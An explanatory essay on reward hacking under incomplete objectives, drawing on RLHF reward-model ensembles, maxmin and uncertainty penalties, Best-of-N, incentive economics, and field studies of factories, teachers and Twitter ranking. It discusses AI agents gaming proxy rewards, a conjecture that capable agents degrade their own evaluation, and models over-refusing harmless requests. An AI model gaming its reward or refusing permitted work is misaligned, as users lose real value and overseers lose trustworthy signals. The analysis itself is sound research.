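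| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Real value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Strange | 9, 8, 9, 3, 8 | 7.4 | 3 | 3 |
| Flattering | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 2 |

When only the plain and strange answers are available, ranking them by average score puts the strange one first. Ranking them by lowest score puts the plain one first, because one model did not share the others' mistake. But all five models make the same mistake about the flattering answer, so its lowest score is as wrong as its average. This may be because the people who compared answers enjoyed flattery and didn't notice that it misled them.

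More generally, one can write the score from model $i$ as

$$\hat r_i=r^*+b+e_i$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward, $b$ is an error that all the models share and $e_i$ is the model's own error. If the individual errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest of five scores is on average $1.16\sigma$ below $r^*+b$. With a hundred models it is about $2.5\sigma$ below. Adding models makes the rule more cautious wherever they disagree but leaves $b$ as it was. When the comparisons contain no information about an attribute, the error from omitting it goes into $b$. A model might disagree with the others about such an attribute by accident, but nothing in its training makes this likely.

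Liu and colleagues included five reward models in their language task, all fine-tuned from the same small network. They averaged the five scores, so they did not test using the lowest one. The resulting chatbot had the highest proxy score but gained only 0.15 on the true reward, less than half the gain under maxmin. Their measure of true reward is also a reward model, so it has a similar weakness to the five models. If its training data also left out an attribute, the experiment would not show any harm to that attribute.

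### How much weight to give disagreement

The lowest score is only one way to use the disagreement. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common rules all come from a single formula:

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

Here $p$ is a probability distribution over the possible rewards for an answer, and a smaller $\beta$ means more caution. The result approaches the average reward as $\beta$ grows and the lowest possible reward as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero. For large $\beta$, the result is close to the average minus the variance divided by $2\beta$, which is the rule of subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. The formula corresponds to the same kind of penalized adversary as in Lanzani's rule.

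If the five scores in the example are equally likely, the strange answer is worth 7.1 at $\beta=10$, 4.6 at $\beta=1$ and 3.2 at $\beta=0.1$. The plain answer is worth 6 at every setting, so fairly mild caution is enough to rank it above the strange answer. The flattering answer stays at 9, because no choice of $\beta$ corrects an error that the whole distribution shares.

Other recent methods replace disagreement with a direct measure of how unfamiliar an answer is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives their general form as $\hat r-\lambda s$, where $s$ is an uncertainty score and $\lambda$ determines how conservative the system is. The system relies entirely on the reward model if $\lambda$ is zero, and chooses the answer with the lowest uncertainty score if $\lambda$ is very large. In that second case, a chatbot would give safe, familiar replies that don't help much,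 which is its equivalent of inaction.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives such a penalty from an explicit worst case. It describes each answer by a list of features $h$ and supposes that the reward model may have the wrong weight on each feature. The error in the weights can't be too large on answers typical of the original model, whose features vary according to a matrix $\Sigma$. If $B$ limits that error, the most that the reward model can overstate the value of an answer is

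$$\sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{h^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h}$$

Suppose one feature normally varies by about 1 and another, independent of it, by about 0.1. An answer with a value of 2 on the first feature alone gets a penalty of $2\sqrt{B}$, and an answer with a value of 2 on the second alone gets $20\sqrt{B}$. As with the chi-squared penalty, behaviour that is rare under the reference policy gets a larger penalty. But this penalty depends only on the listed features, so two answers with identical features get identical penalties, even if one harms the user in a way that no feature measures.

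The choice of $\lambda$ matters a great deal in Best-of-N, where a language model writes $N$ answers and the system keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a penalty of this kind to that method. Suppose one answer in a thousand exploits a flaw in the reward model and so gets the top score. The system then picks a flawed answer about 1 percent of the time when $N$ is ten, and about 63 percent of the time when $N$ is a thousand. Subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar answers can prevent this if the flawed answers are also the unfamiliar ones.

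Best-of-N sampling can make any particular answer at most $N$ times as likely as it was under the original model. If an omitted attribute can only make answers worse, the average hidden harm is therefore at most $N$ times that of the original model, as with a quantilizer. A developer can lower this bound by reducing $N$, without knowing what the reward model leaves out. At $N=1$, the system behaves like the original model.

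Disagreement among human annotators may reveal problems that disagreement between networks misses. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a reward less weight when the networks disagree and also when annotators' ratings differ widely. If two of five annotators notice that an answer is misleading, the spread in ratings shows a problem even if every network has learned to predict the same average. Giving a reward less weight is cautious only if zero is a poor outcome, because halving a reward of −4 makes an action more attractive. Annotators who each read a single answer may also agree because they all miss a harm that builds up only over thousands of answers.

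## Field evidence on what happens to unmeasured attributes

Paying people for only part of their job creates much the same problem as giving an AI agent an incomplete objective, and economists have studied the pay problem for longer. Their theory predicts when the unpaid part of the work will suffer, and experiments in factories and schools have tested that prediction. An audit of how Twitter ranked posts also provides direct evidence about one deployed algorithm.

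### Why a fixed wage can be best

Employers often pay a fixed wage even when they could measure some of the work and pay a bonus for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain this with a model of a worker who divides effort among several tasks. A bonus makes people work harder, but it also draws their attention to whatever earns it. A school that pays teachers for test scores may get more drilling in basic skills, less creative thinking, and some cheating. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

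Suppose a test measures basic skills, with some noise, and nothing measures thinking skills. The best bonus per unit of measured performance is then

$$\alpha=\frac{B_1-B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+r\sigma^2\,(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the school of slightly more effort on basic skills and on thinking skills. The $C$ terms describe how quickly effort becomes more burdensome. The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is how much effort on thinking skills the teacher drops for each extra unit on basic skills, so the numerator is the net value of that extra unit. The denominator lowers the bonus when scores are noisy (a large $\sigma^2$) and the teacher dislikes risk (a large $r$).

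In an invented example, an extra hour of test practice is worth 10 to the school and an hour of discussion is worth 8. If each extra hour of practice displaces half an hour of discussion, its net value is 6, so the bonus should be no more than 6. If it displaces a full hour and discussion is worth 12, the net value is −2, and the school should not reward test scores at all. If the two kinds of teaching instead make each other easier, $C_{12}$ is negative, and the school should offer a larger bonus than it would if they were unrelated.

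In another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples, a homeowner hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. The builder will work a certain number of hours without a bonus and divides them between speed and detail. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, makes an hour spent on speed pay more than an hour spent on detail, so the builder spends every hour on speed. Under a fixed wage, the builder doesn't care how the hours are divided and follows the homeowner's wishes. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this explains why home remodeling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, while contracts with commercial buyers, who can specify and check quality more easily, often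 do.

A fixed wage is much less drastic than switching an agent off, because it removes the incentive but keeps the worker. The result depends on people doing some useful work without a bonus. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is to follow a reference policy without optimizing the proxy any further. This is attractive if the reference policy already does useful work, as a language model's does, but much less attractive if the policy is an untrained network.

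The homeowner also reaches this decision without assuming the worst. They know what each kind of attention is worth and how the builder will respond, and the bonus is a mistake on average. The builder who chases the bonus only neglects the details, whereas the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's worst case actively destroys the omitted attribute for almost no gain in the proxy.

### The same model applied to AI

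Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI agents. An agent divides a limited budget of effort among $N$ aspects of quality, and its developers' evaluation covers only $K$ of them. The agent behaves as though it gave each aspect the weight

$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers aspect } i\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

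where $w_i$ is the aspect's true value to the user, $r_i$ is its weight in the evaluation, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. The omitted aspects lose the largest share of their true weight. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into them than would be ideal, and usually puts in less, so the user gets less than the best possible result.

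How much less depends on $\lambda$. Suppose an answer has two equally valuable aspects, clarity and accuracy, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation covers only clarity and gives it its true weight. At $\lambda=0.5$, the agent puts 80 percent of its effort into clarity, and the total value is 5 percent below the ideal. At $\lambda=0.9$, it puts 99 percent into clarity, and the total value is 23 percent below the ideal. These figures are original calculations from the published model.

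This proof compares the agent with a perfect one, whereas maxmin compares it with no agent. In Wang and Huang's model, zero effort produces zero quality, and effort never pushes any aspect below zero. Every agent that does some work is therefore better than none, and a maxmin user who accepted the model would leave the agent on. The model describes neglect but cannot represent an agent that damages something the user already has.

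Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools. Each pair of tools can interact, so the number of aspects grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of aspects it covers shrinks towards zero. They cite their first result to conclude that the distortion must grow too. But that result shows only that some distortion exists whenever the evaluation omits something, not that omitting more increases the distortion.

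In the example with $\lambda=0.5$, adding 98 unevaluated aspects of equal value reduces the loss from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, because clarity becomes a small part of what the agent cares about. If the weight on clarity instead equals the combined value of all the aspects, the loss rises from 11 percent with two aspects to 80 percent with a hundred. So the conclusion requires a further assumption about how strongly the evaluation rewards the aspects it covers.

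The paper does not test any of this on real systems. It suggests giving the same model more tools and measuring the aspects that nobody evaluates, which would be a fairly direct test. It also conjectures that sufficiently capable agents will start to degrade the evaluation itself, but offers only a partial argument for this.

### Quantity pay in Chinese factories

To test the theory on workers, an experimenter has to measure something they believe nobody is measuring. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, did this in five factories in Fujian, China, where workers did simple tasks, such as packaging, to produce clocks, alarms and GPS devices. Managers recorded how much each worker produced but inspected at most 5 percent of the items, and they didn't record who had made the defective ones. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every item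 and traced any defects to a worker.

The experiment covered 126 workers, most of them for about three days. After a baseline period, each worker spent one round with a bonus for output above an hourly target and another with only an encouraging letter. Half the workers had the bonus round first. The bonus added about 40 percent to base pay.

Output was about 16 percent higher with the bonus than with the letter alone, and Hong and colleagues estimate that the defect rate rose by 72 percent. They got that estimate from a regression on logarithms, which they had to adjust because a quarter of the hourly observations had no defects. The simple averages are easier to interpret. Workers made 0.9 percent of the possible errors at baseline, 1.2 percent with the letter and 1.6 percent with the bonus.

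The unmeasured attribute got worse, as the theory predicts, but output net of defects still rose in every version of the analysis. By a rough calculation that gives each item one chance of a defect, 100 items made under the letter contain 1.2 defects, and the 116 items made under the bonus contain about 1.9. The factory gets 16 more items and about two-thirds of a defect more, so it gains unless one defect does as much harm as losing about 25 items (ignoring the cost of the bonus). A faulty wall clock is unlikely to do that much harm, but an alarm that fails during a burglary might.

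The effect also depended on how the factory normally paid its workers. Among workers on a flat hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29 percent and the defect rate by 97 percent. Among those already on piece rates, output rose by less than 4 percent, with no statistically significant change in defects. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) report the same contrast in the published article. This doesn't show that piece rates protect quality, because those workers may have made most of the trade-off between quantity and quality before the experiment began.

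### When somebody might be watching

Most earlier field studies had found little or no effect on quality. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because the workers knew that someone could see the unrewarded part of their work. Two of these researchers had earlier tested a quantity bonus in one of the same factories, on tasks where managers could observe quality, and quality didn't fall. In a well-known study of windshield installers, piece rates raised output, but installers had to replace any defective windshield at their own cost.

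In an experiment at an economics journal, Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014) paid referees for submitting their reports on time. The referees became faster. The quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, didn't change, but their anonymous reports to the authors became slightly shorter.

Leaving an attribute out of someone's pay may do little harm if another person can still see it and respond. This suggests that an AI recommender whose reward omits user well-being may do less harm if its developers regularly survey users about it. But the parallel holds only if the developers act on the survey. A factory worker worries about their reputation, whereas a survey has no effect on a recommender unless it changes how the recommender is trained or used.

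### Teachers paid for test scores

Two large trials tested Holmstrom and Milgrom's school example. In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer studied a program in Kenya that rewarded primary school teachers for their students' exam scores and penalized them for students who didn't sit the exam. The trial compared 50 rural schools chosen at random for the program with 50 others (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2012). The researchers had worried that teachers might raise average scores by making weak students repeat a year or drop out.

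The dropout rate didn't change, and more of the enrolled students took the exams. Scores rose on the exams that counted towards the reward but not on unrelated ones. Teachers didn't come to school more often or set more homework, but they held more test preparation sessions. The gains disappeared after the program ended, according to the NBER's summary of *Teacher Incentives* (2003). In this case, the unrewarded attributes mostly didn't change. The program spent money on a temporary rise in the proxy, which was wasteful but not disastrous for the students.

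The results from India were better. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports a randomized trial in government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh. The full sample had 500 schools and about 55,000 students (Marginal Revolution, *Teacher Performance Pay*, 2009). Teachers received about \$14 a year for each percentage point by which their students' math and language scores improved (Social Programs That Work, *Evidence Summary for Teacher Performance Pay in India*).

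After two years, students in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. They also did better in science and social studies, for which teachers received no bonus. Social Programs That Work reports average gains of 6 to 13 percentile points in the four subjects over two to three years. Muralidharan and Sundararaman found improvement on both conceptual and mechanical questions, so the students had learned more than how to pass a particular test.

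A child who reads better can learn more from a science textbook, so effort on a rewarded subject may have helped the unrewarded ones. This resembles the case in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula where the two kinds of teaching support each other. Before the Indian program began, it would have seemed reasonable to include in the uncertainty set a user who cared only about science and a world in which science teaching suffered. With both in the set, maxmin would have rejected the program, and the schools would have gained nothing.

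### Ranking by engagement

Twitter's algorithm is closer to the recommender example. In 2023 it ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it. Clicks and replies show what holds people's attention, but not what people would choose on reflection or how the posts affect their view of others.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited this ranking with 806 American users in February 2023 (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. The table gives the algorithm's effect relative to the chronological list, in standard deviations.

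| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Author expresses hostility toward a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets: all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets: political tweets | −0.18 |

Some of the omitted attributes improved and others worsened. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall and felt happier reading them, but they felt angrier, thought less of their political opponents and liked the political tweets less. These changes are moderate. If opinions follow a normal distribution, a drop of 0.17 standard deviations moves the typical response from the 50th percentile to about the 43rd.

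The chronological list is a baseline the company could have kept. Under a maxmin rule, the company would have kept it if the uncertainty set included a user who cared mainly about political hostility. Keeping it would have protected that user, but the average user would have missed a small improvement.

Milli and colleagues also built an alternative list from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, out of roughly twenty collected per user. This list was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward the user's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Adding one omitted attribute to the objective therefore reduced another, exposure to opposing views. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and users didn't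 see more from their own side.

The audit captures only one moment, so it can't show whether a worse view of opponents lasts. A separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking on political polarization after up to three months. But neither study measures what happens when users learn which posts the algorithm favours and write more of them. That would also change the chronological list, so comparing the two lists could understate the harm.

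### How much this says about AI agents

The unmeasured attribute worsened in the factories and in parts of the Twitter audit, hardly changed in Kenya, and improved in India. Nobody in these studies severely damaged it for a negligible gain. If an AI agent behaved like these workers and teachers, a user would have good reason to leave the most wasteful paths out of the uncertainty set, and maxmin might then allow the agent to act.

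However, people start with motives other than the incentives they are given. Before any bonus, the factory workers made less than 1 percent of the possible errors, although managers inspected so few items that workers would rarely have faced consequences for carelessness. In Wang and Huang's terms, the workers' $\lambda$ was well below 1. An agent trained only on a proxy has no such motives unless it starts from a model that has already learned some of them.

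Twitter's algorithm did not account for political hostility, yet the harm was moderate. The algorithm could only reorder posts that people had written, and this limit may explain the moderate harm better than any general tendency for omitted attributes to survive. An agent that can write posts, run code or spend money has many more ways to raise its proxy score.

Field studies also have a selection problem, because researchers can report on an attribute only if they thought of it and found a way to measure it. Science scores and defect rates are omitted attributes because nobody paid for them, but they are easy to count. The trials therefore give much better evidence about attributes that a designer knowingly leaves out than about those that nobody has thought of. Even for the known attributes, a three-day experiment could miss damage that takes years to appear.

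### Caution in practice

Organizations that can't measure part of a job usually keep doing it, but weaken the incentives and supervise the work in other ways. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies by Anderson and Schmittlein of why electronics companies used employees in some sales districts and independent representatives in others. The best predictor of using employees was how hard it was to measure individual sales. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer can pay employees a fixed wage and forbid them to sell competing products, whereas independent representatives work for strong commissions. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that a bonus for the first doesn't draw effort away from the second. A developer could similarly let one agent optimize delivery times and have a different, less strongly optimized system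 answer complaints.

Deployed language models sometimes refuse harmless requests, which is a kind of inaction. A person who asks how to kill a frozen computer program may get a refusal because the wording resembles a question about violence. Developers reward the model in training for declining dangerous requests, and it learns to decline some that only look similar. These refusals show the downside of excess caution, but they don't test the theorems about maxmin, because the model doesn't compute a worst case over the objectives a user might have.

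A model that refuses dangerous requests can also turn away many harmless ones, because most requests are harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request in a thousand is dangerous and that a model refuses 95 percent of the dangerous requests and 2 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it refuses 95 dangerous ones and 1,998 harmless ones, or about 21 harmless requests for each dangerous one. That tradeoff may be worthwhile if the dangerous requests are for help with a weapon, but not if they are for rude jokes. A model following maxmin would refuse all 100,000 if answering any request could do harm and refusing counted as zero.

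An incomplete objective can cause this kind of caution. If developers penalize harmful answers but forget to reward helpful ones, helpfulness becomes the omitted attribute, and training reduces it to improve the model's safety score. Refusing can also cause harm, so it isn't always a safe baseline. Someone who asks whether two medicines are dangerous to combine and gets no answer may take both.
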